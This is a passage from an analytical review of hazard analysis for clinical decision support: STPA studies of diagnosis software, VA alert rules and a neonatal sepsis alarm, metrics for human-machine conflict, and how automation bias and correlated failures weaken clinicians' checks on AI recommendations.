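Hagiwara and colleagues identify five hazards: over-reliance, algorithm aversion, unclear explanations, a breakdown in communication, and a misalignment between the clinician's understanding and the system's output. All five concern the relation between clinician and software, and none refers to what is wrong with the patient. This causes a problem when each hazard is turned into a constraint. Under the constraint against misalignment, the clinician's understanding "must align with the CADx [computer-aided diagnosis] system's outputs".

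Taken literally, this constraint forbids a correct override. If the software reports a melanoma and the clinician correctly recognises a harmless mole, her understanding doesn't align with the output. Of the eight combinations, the constraint rules out all four conflicts, two of which are harmless, and permits both shared mistakes, so a clinician could satisfy it by agreeing with every output.

Hagiwara and colleagues probably mean only that the clinician should correctly understand what the software has reported. Their design guidelines support this reading, since they recommend critical evaluation of the output and measures against automation bias. The constraint would be safer if it required the clinician to know what the system concluded, from which data and with what confidence, before deciding whether to follow it. Two other constraints, that the clinician must not rely "too heavily"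 on the system and must avoid algorithm aversion, have a related weakness, because a reviewer cannot use either one to tell whether a particular decision complied.

The team also built a prototype screen that shows the software's confidence, a summary written by a language model, and a score for how well different explanations of the same diagnosis agree. They thought poor agreement might be a sign that the clinician should look more closely, and they tried the idea on 40 images of moles and melanomas classified by AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

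Two of the explanation methods produce heat maps of the parts of an image that most affected the result. Hagiwara and colleagues measured how well the two maps agreed by dividing the area that both highlighted by the area that at least one highlighted. The average was 0.13, where 1 would mean identical maps. Two other methods score the influence of higher-level visual concepts instead of individual pixels. Their average agreement was 0.70 on a different measure, cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two lists of scores. Because the measures differ, the two averages do not show how much better the concept-based explanations are.

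The heat-map score would make a poor warning as it stands. Hagiwara and colleagues count agreement of 0.4 or less as low. The score can't be negative and averages 0.13, so at most 13 of the 40 images can have reached 0.4, and the screen would warn about at least 27. In their example, the software labels an unusual mole a melanoma with high confidence, and an agreement score of 0.363 prompts the clinician to look again. Yet 0.363 is nearly three times the average, so the two heat maps agreed unusually well on this image.

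The clinician in that illustration is hypothetical. Hagiwara and colleagues tested no clinicians, and they leave the effect of the scores on trust and workload to future studies. They also point out that explanations can agree because they reflect the same mistake in the model, and that disagreement doesn't prove a diagnosis wrong. The experiment measured whether explanations match, so it doesn't show whether the clinician should follow the diagnosis.

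### Alerts at Veterans Affairs

The VA analysis covers a system already in everyday use, Oracle's electronic health record with its built-in alerts. Thomas and colleagues interviewed the people who maintain it and drew a control structure that includes many people besides the clinicians who see the alerts. Clinical councils (groups of specialists) request new alert rules. A health IT team writes and repairs the rules, and the vendor supplies about a third of them ready-made. Of the 13 unsafe control actions they examine in detail, seven are actions by the IT team and four are actions by clinicians.

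Several entries in the full list concern conflicts. The software can create a "hard stop", which prevents a clinician from submitting an order. This is unsafe if the patient needs the treatment, or if the block continues after the clinician has documented the reason for overriding it. The software can also cause harm by suppressing an alert because a clinician overrode it once, when the patient's condition has since changed and the alert should appear again.

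The analysis also found that the clinician's and the software's actions can combine to cause harm without conflicting. When a clinician orders two drugs together, the software may check each against the patient's existing medicines but not against the other. If the two drugs interact badly, the clinician gets no alert, and the hospital has no record of an override.

Missing feedback is one of the main findings. The IT team usually learns that a rule is broken only when a clinician submits a ticket. Detailed logs are kept for only 30 days, so the team struggles to diagnose older problems. It receives no structured reports from investigations of patient injuries, even when a rule directly contributed to the injury. VA staff carefully record the reason for each rule when they approve it, but the running rule isn't linked to that record. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of chief medical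 information officers with similar findings. In the previous year, 93% had seen at least one decision support malfunction, and they most often learned of malfunctions from user reports.

The other main finding is that no one owns the rules. The VA has about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them. Keeping the rules clinically up to date isn't part of the IT team's job, though many groups assume it is. In a few specialties, such as pharmacy, experienced users informally look after their specialty's rules.

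An outdated rule repeatedly causes conflicts between clinicians and the system. Suppose a blood-pressure rule still uses the general target after new guidelines have lowered the target for older patients. Clinicians who follow the new guidelines will repeatedly and correctly override the rule. Someone responsible for the rule could notice this pattern and correct it. If nobody is responsible, the overrides are counted but don't lead to a correction.

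Even an up-to-date rule can suit one group of clinicians and not another. One VA rule automatically replaces the weight used for calculating doses with the latest measurement. Staff on hospital wards value it because doctors there often forget to enter a weight. Cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy, and when a measurement at a routine visit changes it, they have to review the treatment plan by hand. The conflict between the software and the cancer specialists began as an unresolved disagreement between two specialties.

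*The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems*, a set of slides by Thomas, Kim and colleagues on the same project, reports that the system produced 10 million alerts in 30 days. Clinicians overrode 85.1% of alerts by one count and 92% by another. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts unread because there are so many. The slides treat the override rate as the rate of nuisance alerts, which are alerts that are false or need no action, and note that performance can suffer once nuisance alerts exceed about 10%.

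An override doesn't necessarily mean that the alert was a nuisance. Some alerts only convey information, and the system records a click on their single "OK" button as an override. A handful of rules contribute most of the 85.1%, and several of these concern administration rather than care. Most importantly, clinicians can override alerts that are correct. In one of the team's own loss scenarios, a clinician dismisses a warning about a dangerous interaction because it looks the same as all the trivial ones. That dismissal would be counted as evidence that the warning was a nuisance.

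The override figures do support a weaker conclusion, that clinicians dismiss alerts so routinely that the hospital can learn very little from a dismissal. The slides recommend replacing "OK" with a choice between accepting and ignoring, and asking clinicians why they reject an alert. This would separate considered overrides from reflexive ones. The hospital would also have to track patient outcomes to learn whether the considered overrides were right.

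Thomas and colleagues caution that their lists of unsafe control actions and scenarios are incomplete. They also didn't measure how many patients the weaknesses had injured, or test whether appointing rule owners would help. The analysis is better evidence about how the VA manages its rules than about how dangerous the weaknesses are.

### When physicians have to use the alarm

A hard stop gives the software authority over the clinician through its design. A hospital policy can have much the same effect without changing the software. Rismani and colleagues describe this in a study of an alarm for late-onset sepsis, which affects newborns some days after birth. Researchers in the Netherlands are developing the alarm for premature babies. It uses linear regression to estimate the likelihood of sepsis before a clinician suspects it, so that testing and treatment can begin sooner.

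The alarm is officially advisory, since a physician makes the final decision. In the control structure, the physician controls the baby's care and the alarm is one of her sources of information. Rismani and colleagues observe that if the hospital requires physicians to use the alarm, it constrains their decisions and in effect becomes a controller above them. They recommend that analysts show control relationships as dependent on context, because the same software can appear in different places in the diagram.

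"Obliged to use" could mean that the physician must look at the alarm but may disagree with it. She then keeps her authority, though she may have to justify herself. It could also mean that she must order tests whenever the alarm sounds, even if she disagrees, in which case she loses part of that authority.

When the alarm sounds for a baby who looks well, a physician under the voluntary arrangement may decide against testing. If the baby has sepsis, her decision is an unsafe control action. Under a duty to test, she orders the tests whatever she thinks. This removes the harmful conflict, in which she dismisses a correct alarm and misses sepsis. It also removes the useful conflict, in which she dismisses a false alarm, so every false alarm now leads to unnecessary tests.

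The physician and the alarm can still conflict when the alarm is silent and she suspects sepsis. A duty to test when the alarm sounds doesn't prevent her from testing when it is silent, but she may be less inclined to if she has come to treat silence as reassurance. An analyst would therefore need to examine "the alarm does not sound when the baby has sepsis" under both arrangements.

A record of overrides would be misleading here. Ignored alarms would fall to zero after the hospital introduced the duty, which would look like better agreement between physicians and the software. The drop would result from the policy and would not show whether the alarm had become more accurate.

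Rismani and colleagues add a cause that ordinary STPA tends to overlook: an AI system can change after the analysis. If developers retrain the alarm, a physician who has learned when to distrust it may be relying on outdated knowledge of its weaknesses. Their evidence about this system is fairly limited, because the lead author worked mainly from a published article and a preliminary meeting with the developer. The point about authority doesn't depend on those details, because it follows from who may refuse whom.

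### Unsafe combinations of actions

The standard steps examine one controller's actions at a time. An analyst can include a second controller in the context, for example "the clinician raises the dose when the software has just raised it", but she has to think of that combination herself. In *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) set out to describe such interactions systematically. They based their work on human teams, whose members divide up roles, hand over authority and help each other complete tasks.

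Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a doctoral thesis of 2024, built a method called STPA-Teaming on this framework. The analyst marks in the control structure how the controllers work together, using nine kinds of interaction that the thesis defines. She then looks for unsafe combinations of control actions, and for causes that lie in the collaboration itself. The search covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Invented examples with the acting version of the noradrenaline pump show what each could mean in a hospital:

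| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Gap | The true pressure is 55. The clinician leaves the increase to the software, but her earlier manual setting has locked it out, so the dose stays too low. |
| Overlap | The true pressure is 55. The clinician and the software each add 0.10, and the dose goes from 0.20 to 0.40 when 0.30 would have been enough. |
| Transfer | The clinician returns control to the software before anyone has re-levelled the transducer. |
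| Mismatch | The clinician believes her setting of 0.10 will hold until she cancels it, but the software replaces it after a minute. |

Only the mismatch is a conflict between incompatible commands. In the overlap, the clinician and the software agree, and either increase alone would have been safe. An analyst searching for disagreements would not find the overlap, and one who considered each controller separately could easily miss it.

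Analysing the two controllers together produces a much longer list of action combinations. If the clinician and the software can each raise, lower or keep the dose, there are 9 pairs of actions to examine for every patient state. If both can also adjust a second drug in the same three ways, there are 81. Kopeikin's method keeps the number manageable with an algorithm that groups actions at a more abstract level, and it automates part of the work.

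Kopeikin tried the method on crewed and uncrewed aircraft that fly as a team and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of any system is likely to find something new, especially when the method's designer carries it out. The trial also gives little evidence of how well the method would work on a hospital ward, where the staff change every shift and the controlled process is a patient.

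Harrington (2025), who also worked on the VA analysis, extends STPA differently in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, adding prompts that help engineers without training in human factors find loss scenarios involving people. One example in the thesis is a death at a Tennessee hospital in 2017, when a nurse took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, from a dispensing cabinet instead of the sedative Versed. The cabinet had undergone a hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training, but their interaction on an understaffed unit had received much less scrutiny. Harrington's own case study concerns over-the-counter laboratory tests, so it doesn't try the prompts on a conflict between a clinician and decision support.

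The analyses of diagnosis software, VA alerts and the sepsis alarm don't use Kopeikin's search for unsafe combinations. That method was demonstrated in aviation, and its value in clinical care has not yet been shown.

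## Measuring conflict as a distance

None of the analyses described so far measures how large a conflict is. The engineers He Wen and Faisal Khan and their colleagues have tried to do this for process plants, where an operator and an automatic controller may both control the same valve. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, cites the Boeing 737 Max crashes as an example of the danger. A sensor fault led the flight software to push the aircraft into a dive, and the software prevented the pilot from pulling up manually. With such a measure, a plant's computer could track a conflict as it develops and warn the operator early.

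### Three differences

Wen defines a conflict as a difference between human and machine in what they observe, how they interpret it, or what they do. A difference in observation typically leads to one in interpretation and then to one in action, but a conflict can also begin at either of the later stages. For each stage, Wen subtracts the human's value from the machine's:

- Observation difference = system's reading − human's reading
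- Interpretation difference = system's interpretation − human's interpretation
- Action difference = system's action − human's action

In the noradrenaline case, the observation difference is 55 − 75, or −20 mmHg. The action difference is 0.30 − 0.10, or 0.20 micrograms per kg per minute.

Wen turns interpretations into numbers using a technique borrowed from image recognition. The analyst lists the possible interpretations, then marks the chosen one with a 1 and the others with a 0. If the list is "too low, on target, too high", the software's interpretation is (1, 0, 0) and the clinician's is (0, 0, 1). The difference is (1, 0, −1), and any difference other than all zeros counts as an interpretation conflict.

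Measuring the difference at each stage separately helps to locate the source of a disagreement. The software and the clinician have the same pressure reading for the 80-year-old, 62 mmHg, but judge it by different targets, so the observation difference is zero and the interpretation difference is (1, −1, 0).

When there are several variables, Wen combines their differences into a Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry:

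d = √(a² + b² + c² + …)

Here a, b and c are the differences in the individual variables. With one variable, d is the difference without its sign, so it is 20 for the readings and 0.20 for the doses.

Wen's doctoral thesis, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (2023), adds that action conflicts occur only if the controller has at least the same priority as the human, because otherwise the human can take over. By this rule, the acting version of the noradrenaline system has an action conflict but the advisory version does not, even though the recommendation and the order still differ by 0.20.

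### When both read the same monitor

Wen breaks each reading down into the normal value and whatever has distorted it:

- System's reading = normal value + sensor fault + cyberattack
- Human's reading = normal value + human error + sabotage

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the normal value:

Observation difference = sensor fault + cyberattack − human error − sabotage

In the noradrenaline case, the normal value is the true pressure of 75. The sensor fault is −20 and the other terms are zero, so the difference is −20. Wen calls this kind of constant offset a bias.

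Now suppose the clinician reads the monitor instead of taking a cuff reading, so her reading is also 20 mmHg too low. The equation has no term for a sensor fault on the human side, so the −20 has to be counted as human error, even though she read the screen correctly. The observation difference is then −20 − (−20), which is zero. If she and the software both choose 0.30, the action difference is also zero. The method detects no conflict, even though the patient gets 50% more of a drug he should be getting less of.

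The faults don't have to be equal for this to matter. If the monitor reads 20 mmHg too low and the clinician's own reading is 15 too low, the difference is only −5. Because the true pressure has dropped out of the equation, very different situations can also produce the same result:

| True pressure | Error in the system's reading | Error in the clinician's reading | Observation difference | Dose the patient needs |
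|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | −20 | 0 | −20 | Lower |
| 55 | 0 | +20 | −20 | Higher |
| 65 | −10 | +10 | −20 | Unchanged |
| 75 | −20 | −20 | 0 | Lower |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lower |

In the first three rows, the software's reading is 55 and the clinician's is 75. A difference this large shows that at least one reading is wrong, but not which one. Both readings can be wrong even when the difference is zero. The fourth row is a common-cause failure, in which one event (the lowered bed) defeats two supposedly separate safeguards.

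The thesis demonstrates the method on a simulated two-phase separator, a tank that separates oil from gas. A sensor fault can't cause the problem there, because the operator and the controller have separate gauges for the oil level. But Wen notes that an attacker may falsify the value on the operator's screen to hide a change. An operator who trusts that screen could agree with the controller throughout the attack.

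### From distance to risk

To turn the distance into a risk, Wen first estimates how severe the conflict is and how probable it is:

- Severity = e^d − 1
- Risk = probability × severity

The number e is about 2.718. Severity is zero when d is zero and grows faster and faster as d increases. For the two noradrenaline doses, severity is e^0.20 − 1, or about 0.22.

This figure depends on the units. If the hospital records doses per hour instead of per minute, the difference is 12 instead of 0.20, and the severity rises to about 163,000. The difference in readings gives a severity of about 485 million in mmHg and about 13 in kilopascals, another common unit of pressure. Nothing about the patient has changed. An analyst could avoid this by first dividing each difference by a reference amount, but the severity formula doesn't include one.

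Units also affect how much each variable contributes to the distance. Suppose the system recommends 250 millilitres of fluid as well as the higher dose, and the clinician orders no fluid. The combined distance is 250.0001, so the disagreement about noradrenaline adds almost nothing. With the fluid in litres, the distance is 0.32 and both disagreements contribute. Reference amounts would solve this too, but somebody would have to make a clinical judgement about how much noradrenaline is as important as 250 millilitres of fluid.

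A more basic fault is that the probability formula leaves out the distance. For distances below a maximum, Wen gives it as P = BETA.INV(P, α, β). BETA.INV is a standard function that converts one number between 0 and 1 into another, along a curve whose shape depends on α and β. The probability, P, is on both sides, so the formula can't be used to calculate a probability from a distance. This is almost certainly a misprint, because in the thesis Wen uses the distance d divided by its maximum in the equivalent formula for interpretation conflicts.

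Even with the corrected formula, the conflict probability depends heavily on the values the analyst chooses for α and β. Suppose the largest possible difference between the noradrenaline doses is 0.40, so a difference of 0.20 is half the maximum. The conflict probability is then 97% with α = 20 and β = 1, 50% with both set to 1, and 7% with α = 1 and β = 10.

Wen, Amin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Situation Awareness Conflict Risk between Human and AI*, assume 20 and 1 for their own example, which is also a simulated separator. The distance is less than 0.01% of the maximum, but Wen's thesis reports a resulting probability of 62%, nearly all of which comes from the choice of α.

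It is also unclear what event this probability refers to. The clinician and the system have already called for different doses, so their disagreement is certain. In ordinary safety analysis, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Here both factors are calculated from the distance, so their product is only the distance on another scale.

There is also no single agreed formula for severity. Wen uses three others in the thesis. One can never exceed 1, while another squares how far a control setting has moved from its usual value and reaches 439 in a simulated chemical reactor. Wen chooses the curves for their general shape and doesn't fit them to accident records, so a risk of 1 in one demonstration can't be compared with a risk of 400 in another.

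### Severity and who is right

If a clinician orders 0.10 when the recommendation is 0.30, the severity of the conflict is 0.22. The severity is the same whether the true pressure is 75, in which case her order protects the patient, or 55, in which case it endangers him. If she accepts the recommendation instead, the severity falls to zero in both cases.

Wen's separator simulation has the same problem. In one episode, sand contaminates the controller's level sensor, and its reading drifts upward while the true level stays normal. The operator, who can see the correct level on another gauge, suspects the sensor and flushes it clean. By then the two readings differ by about 0.15 metres. In a later episode, the operator and the controller push the valve in opposite directions until it breaks, and the tank overflows. The readings differ by 0.30 metres when the valve breaks, and Wen calculates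 a risk of 1.00, the maximum. But the formula already gives 0.77 at a difference of 0.05 metres, so the harmless episode also scores close to 1.

When the valve breaks, the differences between operator and controller shrink to zero as the tank fills. Wen normally treats a shrinking difference as a sign that a conflict is resolving, but rightly dismisses it as meaningless here. A shrinking difference would be just as meaningless if the clinician gave up on her cuff reading and accepted the monitor's reading of 55. Re-levelling the transducer would also bring the difference to zero but, unlike accepting the 55, would correct the error.

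Sometimes neither side in a conflict is wrong. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) review research on conflict between people and AI, including control-theory studies of observation, interpretation and action. They argue that existing work may not fully capture reasonable disagreements, where both sides can justify their analysis. Dr Parker's choice between a full dose of anticoagulant and none involves such a disagreement. The large distance between the two doses doesn't indicate that anyone has made a mistake.

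The distance also depends on which clinician is on duty. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* compares language models with anaesthetists who graded the health of patients in written cases. The models disagreed with the anaesthetists mainly on cases where the anaesthetists also disagreed with each other. The study attributes this more to ambiguity in the cases than to gross errors by the models. In such a case, the same output could match one anaesthetist's grade, giving a distance of zero, but differ from another's.

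### Measuring what a clinician thinks

A hospital can find the action difference in its records, which contain both the recommendation and the order. The observation difference is harder to find, because the clinician may never enter the cuff reading that changed her mind. She may also leave no record of her interpretation.

Wen acknowledges this difficulty, writing that "the human decision-making process is still a black box". One proposal is to express observation, interpretation and action through their effect on the process, such as the level in a tank. Wen concedes that this is debatable because it doesn't reflect what human observation, interpretation and action really are. In the noradrenaline case, it would mean inferring the clinician's thinking from the patient's blood pressure. But she might have halved the dose because she trusted the cuff, because she was worried about his heart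 rhythm, or because she misread the monitor.

Wen and colleagues call measuring interpretation the most challenging part of their study. In place of human operators, they use a proportional controller, which reacts more strongly the further the oil level is from its target. They simulate a misunderstanding by raising the strength of its reaction from 0.2 to 1. This may be a fair imitation of an operator who overreacts, but it doesn't show how to find out what a real operator believes.

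The distance between interpretations is calculated as cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Cross-entropy can be above zero even when two parties agree completely, so it is not a true distance. If the clinician and the software both give a 50% chance that the pressure is too low and a 50% chance that it is too high, their cross-entropy is 0.69, and the formula would count their shared uncertainty as conflict.

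The largest possible value also depends on how many interpretations the analyst lists. Wen and colleagues give it as 36.04 for one interpretation, 18.02 for two and 0.04 for a thousand. Cross-entropy should be infinite under complete disagreement, because the calculation involves the logarithm of zero. The figure of 36.04 matches the negative logarithm of the smallest rounding step in ordinary computer arithmetic, and the other values are 36.04 divided by the number of interpretations. The maximum therefore seems to come from the software's rounding and the length of the list rather than from the operator or the plant.

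### Resolving a conflict

In *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, Wen and Khan (2024) move from measuring conflicts to resolving them. They adapt the ways people settle disputes to human-AI conflict, and propose a mathematical model that quantifies conflict risk and identifies strategies to minimise it. They apply the model to the control of a two-phase separator.

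Minimising conflict risk makes sense if the risk measures danger to the plant or the patient. But with the 2023 formulas, either side could bring the risk to zero just by giving in. As an alternative, Wen had earlier suggested referring the conflict to a third person outside the human–AI system.

No clinical application of the method appears to have been published. The known demonstrations are simulations of process equipment, and Wen recommends empirical studies in several sectors. The observation difference is the most promising part of the method for a hospital, because software would need it to compare cuff and transducer readings, the check suggested earlier.

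The hospital would first have to decide how large a difference should trigger a warning. In the separator study, Wen sets the limit at one standard deviation of the normal variation, and admits that this may be strict. If the differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them will exceed that limit when nothing is wrong. Hourly comparisons would then produce nearly eight false warnings a day for each patient. A limit of two standard deviations would reduce that to about one a day, but would miss more of the smaller errors.

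The studies that Zamith and colleagues cite suggest that cuff readings may also be higher or lower on average than arterial-line readings, so a hospital would need paired readings from its own patients before it could set a sensible limit.

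## The assumption that clinician and system fail independently

A clinician can't catch an unsafe recommendation if she makes the same mistake as the software. To estimate how much protection her checks provide, a safety analyst has to know how often she and the software are wrong together. Analysts often simplify this by multiplying the software's failure rate by the clinician's, which assumes that the two fail independently.

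### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose 5% of a system's recommendations are unsafe and the clinician misses 10% of errors. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so 0.5% of recommendations, or 50 in every 10,000, lead to an unsafe action.

Multiplying the clinician's and the system's failure probabilities is the calculation at an AND gate in a fault tree. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, by Jafarli and Al-Douri, applies this calculation to pilots' errors in the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX.

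Multiplying is correct if the 10% is the clinician's miss rate for the unsafe recommendations she receives. A hospital is more likely to have a different figure, such as how often clinicians working alone misjudge this kind of patient. An analyst who uses that figure assumes clinicians do no worse on the patients the software gets wrong than on other patients. The two failures are independent only if learning that a recommendation is unsafe doesn't change the estimate of how likely the clinician is to be wrong.

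If they are not independent, the analyst can use the formula for two correlated yes-or-no events:

P(both fail) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here p is the software's failure rate, q is the clinician's, and ρ is the correlation between the two failures, which is zero if they are independent. With p = 0.05, q = 0.10 and ρ = 0.3, the square root is about 0.065, and the formula gives 0.005 + 0.020, or about 2.5%, five times the earlier result. Since 5% of recommendations are unsafe, the clinician accepts about 49% of the unsafe ones, compared with 10% if the failures were independent.

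The clinician's overall failure rate is still 10%. She misjudges 49% of the patients for whom the software is wrong and about 8% of the others. A test on a random sample of patients would give 10% whether the correlation was 0 or 0.3, so the hospital can't detect the problem by testing her separately from the software.

A correlation of 0.3 is larger than it sounds, because the highest possible value in this example is about 0.69. At 0.69, the clinician would accept every unsafe recommendation.

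### Why they fail on the same patients

The simplest reason clinician and system may not fail independently is that they use the same data. In the noradrenaline case, a clinician who reads only the monitor gets the same false 55 mmHg as the software. Something similar happened on Flight 302. Jafarli and Al-Douri report that a faulty sensor on the left of the aircraft gave an angle of up to 74.5 degrees, while the sensor on the right never exceeded 15.3. The false value reached both the flight software and the captain's display.

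Shared data can be less obvious than a shared sensor. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses. If the doctor never asks about a symptom, the assistant doesn't hear about it either. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, with the suggestions shown or hidden at random. The assistant produced them even when they were hidden.

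In consultations where the assistant was wrong and its suggestions were hidden, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake about 39% of the time. This overlap must come from what the doctors asked or from the difficulty of the cases, which the researchers had chosen to be hard, rather than from automation bias. When the suggestions were visible, the figure was about 56%. The increase could be due to automation bias, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

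Training can also make a system repeat clinicians' mistakes. Suppose doctors at a hospital have often mistaken infection for dementia in confused elderly patients. Software that learns from their decisions will tend to make the same mistake, and its judgement will look familiar to the next doctor who checks it. Adding more records from the same doctors would only reinforce the mistake.

A clinician who sees the system's recommendation before forming her own judgement may never form an independent one. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 19.8% of the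 time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Time pressure may add to this effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In about 7% of assessments, an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time limits did not make these errors more frequent, but made them larger, because the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. The 7% can't replace the 10% in the calculation, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right.

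The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work.

Clinicians could also lose skill if they rarely decide without the software. This would raise the 10% itself, probably most for the kinds of patient they have left to the software. A miss rate that a hospital measured before introducing the software could then be out of date a few years later. Experiments that last a few hours or weeks can't measure this effect.

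### Beta factors and levels of dependence

Engineers have long faced the same problem with duplicate equipment. In the beta-factor model, they assume that a fraction β of a part's failures have a cause that also disables its duplicate. Suppose each of two identical sensors is wrong 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are wrong 0.01% of the time. If β is 0.1, both are wrong about 0.11% of the time, nearly all of it because of the shared cause. A third identical sensor would barely help, because the shared cause would affect it too.

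A clinician and a piece of software are not duplicates, but the analyst can adapt the idea by letting β be the fraction of unsafe recommendations whose cause also misleads the clinician. She accepts all of those, and she misses the rest at her usual rate, q:

P(she accepts an unsafe recommendation) = β + (1 − β)q

Suppose that 200 of the 500 unsafe recommendations come from a false monitor reading and that the clinician has no other reading. She accepts all 200 and 10% of the other 300, for a total of 230, or 46%. Unlike a correlation of 0.3, this model is based on shared causes, which a hospital can look for, count and try to fix.

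The model is less suitable for automation bias. If a clinician would have chosen correctly but changes her mind when she sees the software's output, its error has caused hers, rather than both errors sharing a cause. Giving her a better sensor may not help, because she may already have had the right information.

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes at work, has a method that covers both situations. Jafarli and Al-Douri trace the field to 1983 and the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, which engineers developed for nuclear power plants. THERP has five levels of dependence between one failure and the next. The analyst chooses a level by considering, for example, whether the same people do both tasks, and how close together in time and place they do them. Each level has a formula that raises the second failure rate. If the software's error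 counts as the first failure and the clinician's usual miss rate is 10%, the results are:

| Level of dependence | Formula | Clinician's miss rate | Unsafe actions per 10,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | q | 10% | 50 |
| Low | (1 + 19q) / 20 | 14.5% | 73 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6q) / 7 | 23% | 114 |
| High | (1 + q) / 2 | 55% | 275 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 500 |

The correlation of 0.3 falls between moderate and high dependence. Under the formulas, even a clinician who almost never makes a mistake on her own will miss at least about 5% of the software's errors at low dependence and 50% at high dependence. An analyst who uses the formulas therefore can't claim a large safety benefit just by assuming an excellent clinician. However, the fractions reflect expert judgement about industrial work and were not derived from clinicians using decision support. The choice of level also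 matters, since moving from moderate to high more than doubles the number of unsafe actions.

### Trials with wrong advice

Researchers can measure a clinician's miss rate directly by giving her advice they know to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment of this kind that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

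The trial randomly assigned participants to two groups of 22. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations for all six cases. The other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, gives an enrolment of 50, six more than the results cover.

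The physicians' top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). Assessors who did not know each physician's group also scored the quality of the reasoning, and the adjusted gap in those scores was 14.0 points.

These averages understate how often the physicians failed when the advice was wrong, because half the cases in the second group had sound advice. Assume that this group did as well on its three sound cases as the other group did overall, with 9.5% wrong. To reach an average of 23.9% wrong across all six, it must have been wrong in about 38% of the flawed cases:

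2 × 23.9% − 9.5% = 38.3%

The adjusted gap gives a higher estimate, 46%, with a range of about 30% to 63%. If only 70% of the physicians looked at the advice and the rest were wrong as often as the comparison group, the first method implies those who looked were wrong in about half of the flawed cases.

In the invented example, 5% of recommendations are unsafe. If clinicians missed 38% to 46% of these, 1.9% to 2.3% of actions would be unsafe, compared with 0.5% if clinician and system failed independently. The corresponding correlations are about 0.22 and 0.28, so the earlier choice of 0.3 is slightly pessimistic.

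The estimate is still uncertain. A physician who got a flawed case wrong did not necessarily choose the diagnosis ChatGPT suggested. The comparison group had correct advice, so the trial can't show how the physicians would have done without any AI. A hospital's software should also be wrong in far fewer than half of cases, so its clinicians could be more trusting than the physicians in the trial, who may have noticed an error early and become suspicious.

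In a larger American study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients described in written cases of acute respiratory failure (sudden severe difficulty breathing). Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), or any combination. The researchers picked cases in which a model had itself been wrong about at least one of these conditions and mixed them with others. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

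| Treatment decisions where the model was wrong | Correct | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The last two columns are error rates among patients who did not need the treatment and patients who did. Clinicians who saw the wrong prediction made the wrong decision 50% of the time, compared with 38% for clinicians without AI. The wrong prediction therefore added about 12 points, and most of the errors reflect the difficulty of the decisions. The comparison with no AI is weaker than the one between the two randomised groups, because every clinician did the cases without AI first.

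Experts sometimes catch an AI's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists in a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, usually recognised its hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the patient's data. The cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses and made fewer errors overall with the model's help. But they often described the hallucinations as mild, and many were easy to check against the record, such as a finding that the heart-scan report never mentioned. A plausible but wrong diagnosis is harder to check. The 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it can't include hallucinations they overlooked.

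### Recording the clinician's judgement first

One remedy is to make the clinician enter her own decision before the software shows its recommendation. She then has to examine the patient's data herself, and the hospital gets a record of her decision before she saw the advice, which it can use to count how often she and the software independently make the same mistake.

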